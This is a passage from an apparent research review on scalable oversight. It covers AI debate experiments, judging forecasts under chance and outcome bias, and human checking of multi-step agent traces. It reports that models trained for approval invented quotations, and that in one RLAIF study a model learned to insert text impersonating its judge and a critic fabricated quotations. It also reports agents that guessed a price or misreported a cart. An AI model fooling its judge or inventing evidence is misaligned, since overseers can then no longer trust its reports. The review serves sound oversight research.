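The verified quotations may matter as much as the opponent. Khan and colleagues point out that a debater could otherwise invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and a judge who can't read the original couldn't tell. The models that Wen and colleagues trained for approval did invent quotations.

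Judges' confidence was also more useful here than in code review. In finished debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Judges who are nearly certain can still be overconfident, though. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

### Judges who already hold a view

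Hardly anybody has an opinion about the obscure science-fiction stories that Michael and colleagues used, and in 91% of their debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%. But people who check AI work often start with a belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct a mistaken one.

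The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments. A participant first said whether, for example, supersonic aircraft exist. The participant then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research and gave up. Someone who doubts that such aircraft exist tends to choose the second, which is false. Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for both statements over three rounds in debate, or for one of them in consultancy, and the participant chose again. There was no source text, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up.

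| Condition and general belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed to wrong | Changed to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 2 | 6 |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 2 | 13 |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 11 | 10 |
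| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 7 | 6 |

Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, but it misled about as many people as it corrected. It also raised average confidence more, from 57% to 73%, compared with 58% to 68% after debate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar result for one-sided conversations with AI. When people had little confidence in their first answer, true and false claims persuaded them equally well. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but such people were rare. Only 21% of first answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

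#### How strong the result is

The improvement after debate remains significant when Carro and colleagues correct for the number of tests they ran (*p* = 0.028). But accuracy started low and rose to only 57.6%, about one and a half standard errors above chance. People who began with a false general belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate, and the gains within each belief group are not significant.

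The figures also don't firmly establish that debate beats consultancy. The significant result compares judges with their own earlier answers. Final accuracy differs between the two groups by about 9 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 8. The debate group also happened to start 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. And consultancy judges chatted with the AI, while debate judges read a finished transcript.

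Two more groups in the study read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. The pooled result is much stronger evidence that reading a debate helps, but it lowers the estimated benefit to about 10 points. Debate is still hard to compare with consultancy because only 80 people went through consultancy.

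*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change better with debate than with consultancy. Carro and colleagues note that people gained less in that study, where they started from higher accuracy.

### Votes and discussion among judges

An organisation could ask several people to judge the same debate. Carro and colleagues estimated how well this would work by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combining their individual answers as votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains are significant (*p* = 0.028), but the analysis reuses answers from the other experiments, so it doesn't independently confirm that debate works.

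Voting magnifies whatever tendency the judges already have. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At *p* = 0.6 that is about 65%, and at *p* = 0.4 it is about 35%. In the constructed groups, the majority vote after the debate was right 83% of the time when most members started with the true general belief, but 42% of the time when most started with the false one.

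Discussion brought no further benefit. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their confidence rose by 5 points. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. Having one person deliberate with two AI models produced a small gain that could easily be chance.

When the study used panels of AI judges that were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than an incorrect one: 25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% against 8.6% in panels of seven. The difference was not significant after correction. It reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas, and in mixed panels of three, 18.7% gave up a correct answer and 25.8% an incorrect one. These results cover only AI judges and don't show that people who are right tend to give in.

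### When an AI judge can see the whole task

Experiments with AI judges cover many more kinds of task, though their results may not carry over to people. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. But Carro and colleagues, comparing the study with their own, note that debate was little better than having the judge answer alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

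The AI judges in the study mostly knew the facts already. A judge that starts out right has little to learn from a debate and can still be misled by it. When no belief had been induced, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after it read debates, though the drop could be chance, while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when an opponent helps if nothing is hidden from the judge. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a second AI (the critic) said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker AI judged the solution. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an assigned answer. The critic helped in three of five model combinations. In those three, the judge's false acceptance rate was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy, while its false rejection rate was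 about the same.

In the two combinations without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. With only five combinations, this explanation of when critics help is a hypothesis, but an organisation could test it before relying on critics. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and rebuttals made no measurable difference.

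### Arguments too long to check

Debate relies on the opponent being able to point to the mistake in a wrong argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a case in which the opponent can't, called the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Suppose two AIs disagree about whether a payment program can ever charge a customer twice. One presents a proof in 1,000 steps that it can't. The other has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but finding the faulty step would mean redoing the whole proof. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%, so the proof is more likely wrong than right. Yet any step the judge examines is almost certainly sound, and an honest opponent has to admit it. Questioning the AI that wrote the proof doesn't help either, because it may not know where the flaw is.

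A flawed long proof can look the same to a judge as a correct one, so accepting such proofs leads to false acceptances and rejecting them leads to false rejections. The problem arises because a debater may be trying to mislead the judge and each step depends on earlier ones, so a single bad step is enough to invalidate the conclusion.

The human experiments barely test this problem, because their judges could usually decide from a few short quotations. Of the 24 debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, only one was hard for an attentive reader to follow. In prover-estimator debate, one proposed remedy, one AI breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The theory behind it is promising, but in the training experiments in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), the AIs learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into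 uninformative exchanges.

### Training with an opponent, and doing without one

Debate can supply the reward in training as well as check finished answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that an AI judge became more accurate after its debaters had trained to win.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an opponent stops a model from learning to fool its judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge replaces human raters. A Gemini model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether each was right. The first model's reward was the share of favourable votes, *r*. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution and received a reward of 1 − *r*. The training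 never used the correct answers, so the researchers could use them to measure how often the judge was wrong.

Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks posing as the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in nearly every solution. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also held up after the peak, which matters more than the 2-point gain because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

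The critic could also learn to fool the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. It was told to confirm correct solutions but learned to attack them anyway, because attacks were rewarded. With a weaker judge, it made up quotations. The word limit kept the contest balanced but left little room to explain a subtle mistake.

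Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, theorizes that the advantage of adding a second AI depends on how much the debaters' knowledge differs. In this theory, when their training data is identical, debate reduces to something close to feedback from a single AI. The Gemini experiment used one model in both roles and still found a benefit, presumably because pointing out flaws was part of the critic's role but not the author's.

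Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a collaborative alternative to debate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They used expert-level questions on which two AI models disagreed and one was right. The models tried to identify the point that caused their disagreement, and either could change its answer. A weaker AI judge then gave the final answer.

| Procedure, AI judges only | Average accuracy |
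|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 62.1% |

The judge contributed almost nothing to collaboration, the procedure that looks best. The two models reached agreement in 607 cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of them. Always trusting the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, higher than any of the procedures. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than collaboration. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to be right and warn that the two may agree on a wrong answer. An evaluator who approves whatever two AIs agree on would then accept the error with more confidence.

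### Which comparison isolates a task property

The human studies differ in what judges could see, how many sides they heard and how persuasive the advocates were:

| Study | What judges had of the source | Who argued | Accuracy, one side | Accuracy, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both experiments | Had not read the full passage | People, one or two rounds | Not tested | About the same as without arguments |
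| Michael and colleagues | Only verified quotations | Practised human debaters | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | Only verified quotations | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Only verified quotations | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 arguments | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | No source, and no looking things up | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Khan and colleagues' comparison of debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues unopposed, best isolates the effect of adversarial pressure. Judges couldn't see the story in either condition, and both conditions used the same AI and the same total number of words. Human judges were about 10 percentage points less accurate in consultancy than in debate. Part of that difference may come from missing information, because half of the consultancy transcripts contained no case for the right answer. Giving judges two independent arguments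 without rebuttals would separate the effect of missing information from that of adversarial pressure. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, AI judges did better with two such arguments than with debate, but human judges in Parrish and colleagues' single-round experiment gained nothing from them.

Michael and colleagues' consultancies come closest to varying how strongly human judges are pressured. Replacing GPT-4 with practised human debaters raised the false acceptance rate from 13% to 40%, with the story hidden from judges in both cases. But GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much of the story per round, so the judges who faced it saw less evidence as well as a less skilled liar.

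None of these comparisons isolates the effect of hidden information on human judges. Several other differences could each account for much of the 30-point gap between Khan and colleagues' 88% and Carro and colleagues' 57.6%. Only Khan and colleagues withheld a text, but Carro and colleagues' judges also lacked the relevant facts, and had no verified quotations to replace them. Carro and colleagues' judges came with beliefs about the subject and judged a single debate each, whereas Khan and colleagues had trained and screened their judges.

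## Forecasts: judging work when chance affects the outcome

Every question in the debate experiments already had an answer, even if the judge couldn't look it up, but the outcome of a forecast hasn't happened yet when someone has to decide whether to rely on it. An evaluator can judge the forecast by its reasoning beforehand or by the outcome afterward.

Neither method shows directly whether a single forecast was good. If an AI gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the AI may still have made the best possible use of the evidence. The ground truth for that forecast would be the probability the evidence supported, which nobody can look up. Researchers therefore score many forecasts against what happened.

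### What a single result can show

A common measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, let *f* be the forecast probability and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the predicted events happen, is a different measure. Good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster's average Brier score is 0.21, while one who correctly says 0% or 100% each day is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.

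Now take an event that really has a 70% chance. Forecaster A says 70% and forecaster B says 90%. If *p* is the true chance, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first part comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second part is the forecaster's own error. A's expected score is 0.21 + 0 = 0.21. B's is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, the same as B would get by saying 50% every time.

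But on a single question, B usually looks better. If the event happens, B scores 0.01 and A scores 0.09. If it doesn't, B scores 0.81 and A scores 0.49. The event happens 70% of the time, so an evaluator who picks the forecaster with the better score picks the wrong one 70% of the time.

More questions help, but slowly. Suppose A and B make the same pair of forecasts on many independent events, each with a 70% chance:

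| Number of questions | Chance that B, the worse forecaster, has the better average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 17 | 20% |
| 84 | 2% |

The last row gives the number of questions at which the expected gap of 0.04 equals two standard errors, a usual threshold for calling a difference real. The gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.18 per question, so the standard error is 0.18/√*n*, and *n* has to be about 84. Even with 84 questions, the observed gap will exceed two standard errors only about half the time.

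If B's forecasts are off by *e*, the number of questions needed is 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*². An error of 10 percentage points instead of 20 would take 336 questions, and an error of 5 points would take 1,344. Questions that depend on the same election or the same stock market provide less information, because they tend to go right or wrong together.

### Judging the reasoning before the event

An evaluator who can't wait for 84 results has to rely on the explanation. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested how well this works, using data from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities for political and economic events and often wrote a short rationale. In the last season, other forecasters rated some of these rationales for usefulness on a five-point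 scale, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. The raters had already forecast the same questions, and they saw each rationale without its probability.

The analysis covers 5,190 rationales, each with at least three ratings. To adjust for question difficulty, the researchers compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the 11 forecasts before it. A rationale's average rating correlated only .07 with the accuracy of its forecast. Among the 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, average rating correlated .40 with accuracy over the season.

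Chance accounts for much of the difference between those two figures. Suppose half of a set of forecasts come from A and half from B, all on separate events with a 70% chance, and an evaluator always correctly rates A's higher. The ratings would still have a correlation of only about .07 with single Brier scores. (The match with the study is a coincidence. Scoring each forecast against a crowd forecast of 70%, which is closer to the study's method, would raise the correlation to about .15.) If the evaluator rated averages over 84 forecasts instead, the correlation would be about .53. An evaluator with good judgement can therefore have a correlation near zero on single forecasts.

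But chance can't be the whole explanation, because another way of rating the same forecasts predicted their accuracy much better. Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o look for 60 patterns of reasoning in each rationale, such as the use of statistics or signs of confirmation bias, and combined the results using a formula fitted to earlier seasons. The resulting scores correlated at .23 with the accuracy of single forecasts.

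The comparison isn't quite fair to the human raters. GPT-4o's input included the probability as well as the rationale, so it could detect mismatches between the two. The formula also used the results of more than 28,000 earlier forecasts. Some of the gap between .07 and .23 may come from information the raters lacked, and some from how they weighed the information they had.

The raters did weigh some things badly. The length of a rationale (measured as the square root of its word count) correlated .62 with its rating, but almost not at all with the accuracy of the forecast. In a model that included all the patterns together, statements of extreme confidence were the strongest warning sign of a poor forecast, but they hardly affected the ratings. A reader who judges as these raters did would be slow to notice what is wrong with B. The ratings helped somewhat in picking out the worst rationales,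 but among the middle and top thirds, a higher rating didn't mean a better forecast.

#### A second set of ratings

Human readers did better on single forecasts in the same paper's newer dataset, which comes from an experiment on teams of forecasters. The analysis covers 42,809 rationales for questions settled in the summer of 2025. The correlation between human ratings and accuracy was .19 for single forecasts, slightly higher than the .16 for the scores based on GPT-4o. For forecasters, the human ratings did worse than those scores (.33 against .46). Length was again the feature most closely related to the ratings, at .53.

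The two datasets differed in several ways. In the newer one, readers rated how much a rationale helped them revise their own forecast instead of how well it followed a checklist. The newer forecasts were also about quantities. Unlike a yes-or-no outcome, a number can show that one forecast was slightly closer than another, so luck may have hidden less of the readers' skill. The study can't show which difference mattered.

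This is indirect evidence about AI work, because people wrote the original tournament's rationales, years before language models could have. The readers' preference for length might do more harm when an AI writes the rationales. In the tournament, people who wrote longer rationales were somewhat more accurate over a season (a correlation of .24), perhaps because they put in more effort. An AI can easily produce a long explanation for any forecast, so length would no longer be a sign of effort.

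### Judging by the result

Someone who evaluates a forecast after the event knows the outcome, which the forecaster didn't. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether people can set that knowledge aside. Its experiments concern decisions under risk, such as whether to operate on a patient, but people who evaluate forecasts face the same problem. Outcome bias means rating a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing to what the evaluator already knows about the decision.

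In the first experiment, 20 students read descriptions of medical decisions and rated the thinking behind them. In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's heart pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students read this case twice, with other cases in between, once where the operation succeeded and once where the man died. They rated the physician's thinking higher when the man survived. Some students remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

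A physician may know more than the description says, so a patient's death could be a real sign of poor judgement. The third experiment avoided this problem by using bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man chose an 80% chance of 300 dollars over a certain 200 dollars. The 40 participants rated his choice well above the midpoint of the scale when he won and well below it when he lost. They also thought less of someone who took the safe option if the bet would have paid off.

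Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier rating.

| Study and decision | Scale | Rating after a good result | Rating after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician operates | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey, man takes the 80% bet | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
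| Aiyer and colleagues, physician operates | −3 to 3 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient chooses operation | −3 to 3 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In the replication, the gap in ratings between success and failure was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. Both effects are large, even though the outcome should not have affected the ratings. But the replication used only one scenario, and because no group rated the decision without learning the result, it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

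#### Do people know they are doing it?

Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first participants whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but showed the bias anyway. In their fourth experiment, they kept only the ratings of people who rejected the use of outcomes, and told everyone that the physician had no further information and wouldn't perform the operation. A smaller bias remained. The replication found the same among the 44 people who said outcomes shouldn't count. But most people in the replication said the outcome should count, with average answers above 4 on a five-point scale. Telling them to be fair would hardly help, since they already thought they were being fair.

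Part of the explanation may be that knowing the result makes people focus on the arguments that fit it. In the second experiment, when a physician had chosen to operate, people who read that the operation succeeded gave more weight to the reasons for operating, and those who read that the patient died gave more weight to the risk. The same test found no such difference when the patient made the decision or when the decision was about a diagnostic test, and Baron and Hershey couldn't explain why.

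#### When the result is good evidence

Evaluators should still consider results. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is legitimate evidence when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. The same is true when the evaluator doesn't know the true odds, as is normally the case for people who use an AI forecaster.

Suppose an AI gives an event a 90% chance, and the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the AI is well calibrated or that such events happen only 70% of the time. If the event fails to happen, the evaluator should become 75% sure that the AI is overconfident, because a failure is three times as likely in that case (30% against 10%). If the event happens, that probability should fall only from 50% to about 44%, so one surprising failure is much stronger evidence than one success. An evaluator who also knows the true odds, as in the roulette experiment, can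 learn nothing more from the result.

People who judge work by its results accept bad work that was lucky and reject good work that was unlucky. Which error is more common depends on the odds. If a reckless choice goes wrong only 8% of the time, 92% of reckless choices will seem fine. Where failures are rare, chance should therefore mainly cause false acceptances. This prediction follows from the arithmetic, and none of these experiments had people judge an AI.

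### People who forecast with an AI assistant

The most direct experiment on AI forecasts is *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024). In it, 991 people answered six questions about the following month, such as the closing value of a stock index and the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean. Everyone could consult a chatbot. One group had GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to follow the methods of very accurate human forecasters. A second group had the same model, deliberately made into a bad adviser with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

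When the researchers put the six questions to both assistants directly, the bad assistant was further from the truth on every one. Its figure for migrants was 471% too high, while the good assistant's was 20% too high. But the people who used the bad assistant were more accurate than the control group and about as accurate as the people who used the good one.

| Error (lower is better) | Weak model, no forecasts | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
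|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average person, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Medians of the group, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The Bitcoin question hid much of the difference between the assistants. It asked for the network's hash rate, a measure of computing power, which many people seem to have confused with the price of a bitcoin. The bad assistant's users gave far higher numbers than the good assistant's users, and these happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, one of six, the good assistant ranked higher, though the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data.

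The main results measure accuracy, so they don't directly show whether people noticed that their assistant was bad. People may have spotted its wild figures and discounted them, or they may have followed it and still gained because a biased number from a capable model was better than their own guess. The last row of the table suggests that a fair number did follow it. When the researchers combined each group's answers by taking medians, the group with the bad assistant did worse than the control group, even though its average member did better. The assistant seems to have prevented the wildest guesses while pulling typical answers in the wrong direction. Better forecasters gained as much from either assistant as weaker ones did, but the test of skill was very short.

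Participants in this experiment couldn't check the assistant's forecasts against the outcomes, which wouldn't be known for more than five weeks. They could judge the forecasts only by the assistant's explanations and their own knowledge, so chance in the outcomes can't have misled them.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured how far people move their answers towards advice. If someone first says 40, hears 60 and settles on 50, the advice has a weight of 0.5. Across 69 participants, the estimated weight was 0.65 for an AI provided by a company, 0.55 for a personal AI and 0.55 for a human expert. These estimates are very uncertain, and a second method, which averages each person's own weights, gives 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, moving the company's AI from highest to lowest. People clearly used the advice, but the study provides no good evidence that they preferred AI to a human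 expert. The weights also don't show whether people moved further towards good advice than towards bad.

Experienced forecasters may be less easily led by AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for signs that the biases of AI models had spread into the community forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The community's forecasts tended to move towards the AI's predictions, but no more than expected if both were moving towards the truth. The community's Brier score of 0.084 was also much better than the best AI model's 0.161, so these forecasters had little reason to defer to a model. The paper warns against applying the result to less expert users. A median can also hide a minority who copy an AI.

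### How builders test forecasting bots

People who build AI forecasters have a strong reason to check whether the forecasts are good. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders who had recently won prizes in forecasting bot tournaments. These bots research a question, reason about it and submit a probability without human help.

Builders can avoid waiting for results by backtesting, which means running the bot on old questions with known answers. Only two builders described doing this. One used between 30 and 100 or more questions and still called the results "really noisy". At about a dollar a question, a thorough test cost around 100 dollars, and even a successful bot would win only a few thousand. The other builder tested on 17 questions. If A and B were two versions of this builder's bot, the worse version would score better on such a test one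 time in five, and most changes to a bot probably matter less than the difference between A and B.

A bot tested on old questions may also find the answers by searching the web, since some articles were written after the event. Restricting it to archived pages doesn't fully solve this. One builder found that a publisher had changed an article after its supposed date, and the new text gave the bot a hint. Such leaks make a bot look better than it is, whereas luck can make it look better or worse.

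#### Noise in a larger test

Even a few hundred questions can be too few to show whether one forecasting method is better than another. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) used 202 settled questions to test whether three different AI models forecast better after reading each other's reasoning. They measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. Log loss fell by 0.020 when the models started with the same information and by 0.022 when each started with different information. Only the first, smaller improvement was statistically significant (*p* = 0.017 against 0.18), because the results of the second varied more from question to question. Given the variation they report, the first improvement would need about 140 questions to reach two standard errors, and the second about 460.

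#### Reviewing by eye

Most of the builders in Dhawka and colleagues' study judged their bots mainly by reading the output, an approach one called "vibes-based". Some read logs all day during development, but after that they spent a few minutes a day or less, often looking only when a forecast seemed strange. One checked the cases where his bot disagreed strongly with the human community and asked himself, "Is my bot being very smart or very dumb?"

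This catches absurd forecasts, such as a near-certain yes from a bot that has misread the question. It is much less likely to catch a forecast of 90% that should be 70%, since neither number looks strange. It also misses any error that the bot shares with the crowd. One builder's code sometimes put the wrong text into the model's instructions, and the resulting answers were probably worse, but not visibly so. A silent defect like this is harder to expose in a forecast than in a program, because no single test case can prove that a probability is wrong.

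Dhawka and colleagues collected accounts of how people work and did not measure errors, so the builders' difficulties don't show that they misjudged their bots more than they would have misjudged other software. All the interviewees had won prizes, so the sample may also be missing people who were badly misled by their own tests.

### Chance, delay and missing information

Chance, delay and missing information usually occur together in forecasting, but they have their effects at different times. Before the event, there is no lucky or unlucky outcome to mislead an evaluator. The tournament's raters and the users of the bad assistant made mistakes because they misread explanations or lacked information they needed. Chance made those mistakes harder for researchers to measure, so we can conclude little from the correlation of .07 alone.

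Chance can also mislead evaluators after the event. Baron and Hershey's roulette experiment is the cleanest evidence, because participants knew the odds and learned the result at once. Neither delay nor missing information can explain why they rated the same bet so differently depending on the outcome. But chance alone doesn't produce this error, because the evaluator must also give the outcome too much weight.

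Delay makes judgement worse because people must rely on the forecast's explanation, or on substitutes such as old questions with leaked answers. They also go without the feedback they need to learn to judge well. No experiment here compared evaluators who waited a day with those who waited a month, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The evidence on missing information is mixed. Hiding the probabilities probably made the tournament's raters less accurate, but nobody tested them with the probabilities visible. When Schneider and Schramm gave their AI forecasters summaries drawn from public commentary about the forecasts on Metaculus, accuracy did not measurably improve. The summaries may have left out what mattered, or the gain may have been too small to detect with 202 questions.

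Chance has a practical advantage over the other properties as a predictor because an organisation can estimate how uncertain a type of event is before anyone judges the work. The formula for A and B then gives the number of results the organisation would need. A team that scores its AI on 20 close elections will probably misjudge it, no matter who does the judging.

A better experiment would use events whose true probabilities the researchers know, such as draws from a deck of cards whose composition they set. An AI would forecast the draws from a sample of earlier ones, and the researchers could check each forecast against the true probability. Some evaluators would see only the AI's reasoning, and others would also see the result, either immediately or some weeks later. Half of each group would also see the sample the AI used. Comparing the groups' errors would show how much chance, delay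 and missing information each contribute to those errors.

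## Agent tasks: errors that carry through many steps

An AI agent that compares prices or repairs software may take dozens of steps before it reports a result. The evaluator sees the result and often a trace, the record of those steps. More steps mean more chances for mistakes and a longer trace to read. The steps may also depend on each other, so that one early mistake spoils the steps after it. Length and dependence usually occur together, but they make errors hard to catch in different ways.

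### Length without dependence

Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of getting each step right, regardless of what happened in the others, and the final result is correct only if every step is. With 20 steps, the chance of a correct result is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Roughly one run in three therefore gives a wrong result, even though the agent gets almost every step right.

Suppose a 20-step run contains one error, and a reviewer has time to read five steps, picks them at random and spots 80% of the errors in what they read. The reviewer has a 5/20 chance of reading the step with the error, so the chance of catching it is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%.

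| Steps in the run | Chance that all steps are right | Chance of catching a single error by reading five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 80% |
| 20 | 67% | 20% |
| 100 | 13% | 4% |

The reviewer judges individual steps equally well in every row. Length causes false acceptances here only because reading time stays fixed. A reviewer who read every step would be back at 80%.

Real reviewers can do better than picking steps at random if they know which steps matter. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents, which search and click through websites for a user. The agents took 12.3 steps on average, but only about three steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest were page loading, dead ends and failed clicks. Two researchers labelled the steps separately and mostly agreed on which ones mattered, but the labelling took them about 20 hours.

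### What dependence adds

In one of those runs, a user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park, a different city. It then correctly applied the filter for students, sorted the results from lowest to highest price, and reported an address. A reviewer who checked only these later steps would have found nothing wrong.

In a 20-step run of this kind, five steps picked at random still have a 20% chance of exposing the error. The difference appears when the reviewer reads more. If the steps are independent and the error could be anywhere, reading any 19 of them has a 76% chance of catching it. If the other steps are all valid given one wrong assumption, a reviewer who checks each step against the one before it can read 19 steps and have no chance of catching the error, because they skipped the step where the assumption was made.

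Dependence between steps can also make an error easier to catch. Someone who compares each page with the original request, instead of with the previous step, may see the wrong city, "Highland Park", again and again. If it enters at the fourth of 20 steps and stays on the screen, a person who checks any five steps will see it at least twice. But an assumption isn't always as visible. A price the agent guessed, for example, looks like any other number in the calculation.

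So dependence should mainly cause false acceptances, and mainly when reviewers check steps one at a time or when the assumption disappears from view.

### People checking a computer-use agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check such work. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, handles files and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

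#### Live tasks

The opening study had people run three tasks at once. They could change the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again.

| Task | Attempts that ended wrongly | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The log reported three items, but the cart held two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetizer section |
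| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed a ticket price |

The aquarium task shows how an early error carries through. The user asked how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save with annual passes if they visited four times in a year. The agent looked for ticket prices but could not find the youth price in six attempts, so it estimated one. The remaining steps were to add up the family's tickets, multiply by four and compare the total with the cost of the passes. Even if that arithmetic was correct, the answer would still depend on a guess. Three of the six people never noticed the estimate. The other three noticed it but didn't reach the right answer either.

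The 10 wrong attempts out of 12 include errors that people saw and couldn't repair, so they are not a false acceptance rate. In the recipe task, one person noticed that a recipe was missing and decided five out of six was "probably good enough". The researchers also gave the teams the benefit of the doubt on the aquarium's other complications. For example, ticket prices varied by day, and only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State.

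The pizza error had a different cause. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, read in the log that all three items were in the cart, and believed it. They could have checked this by looking at the cart, without following a chain of reasoning.

#### Summaries of the process

In the next study, 12 people, including eight from the live tasks, judged answers from runs that had already finished. Each answer came with the full trace and one of three summaries: a flowchart of what the agent had done, a short text that cited its sources, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the checklist. Each type of summary was used on different tasks, so easier tasks could explain the difference.

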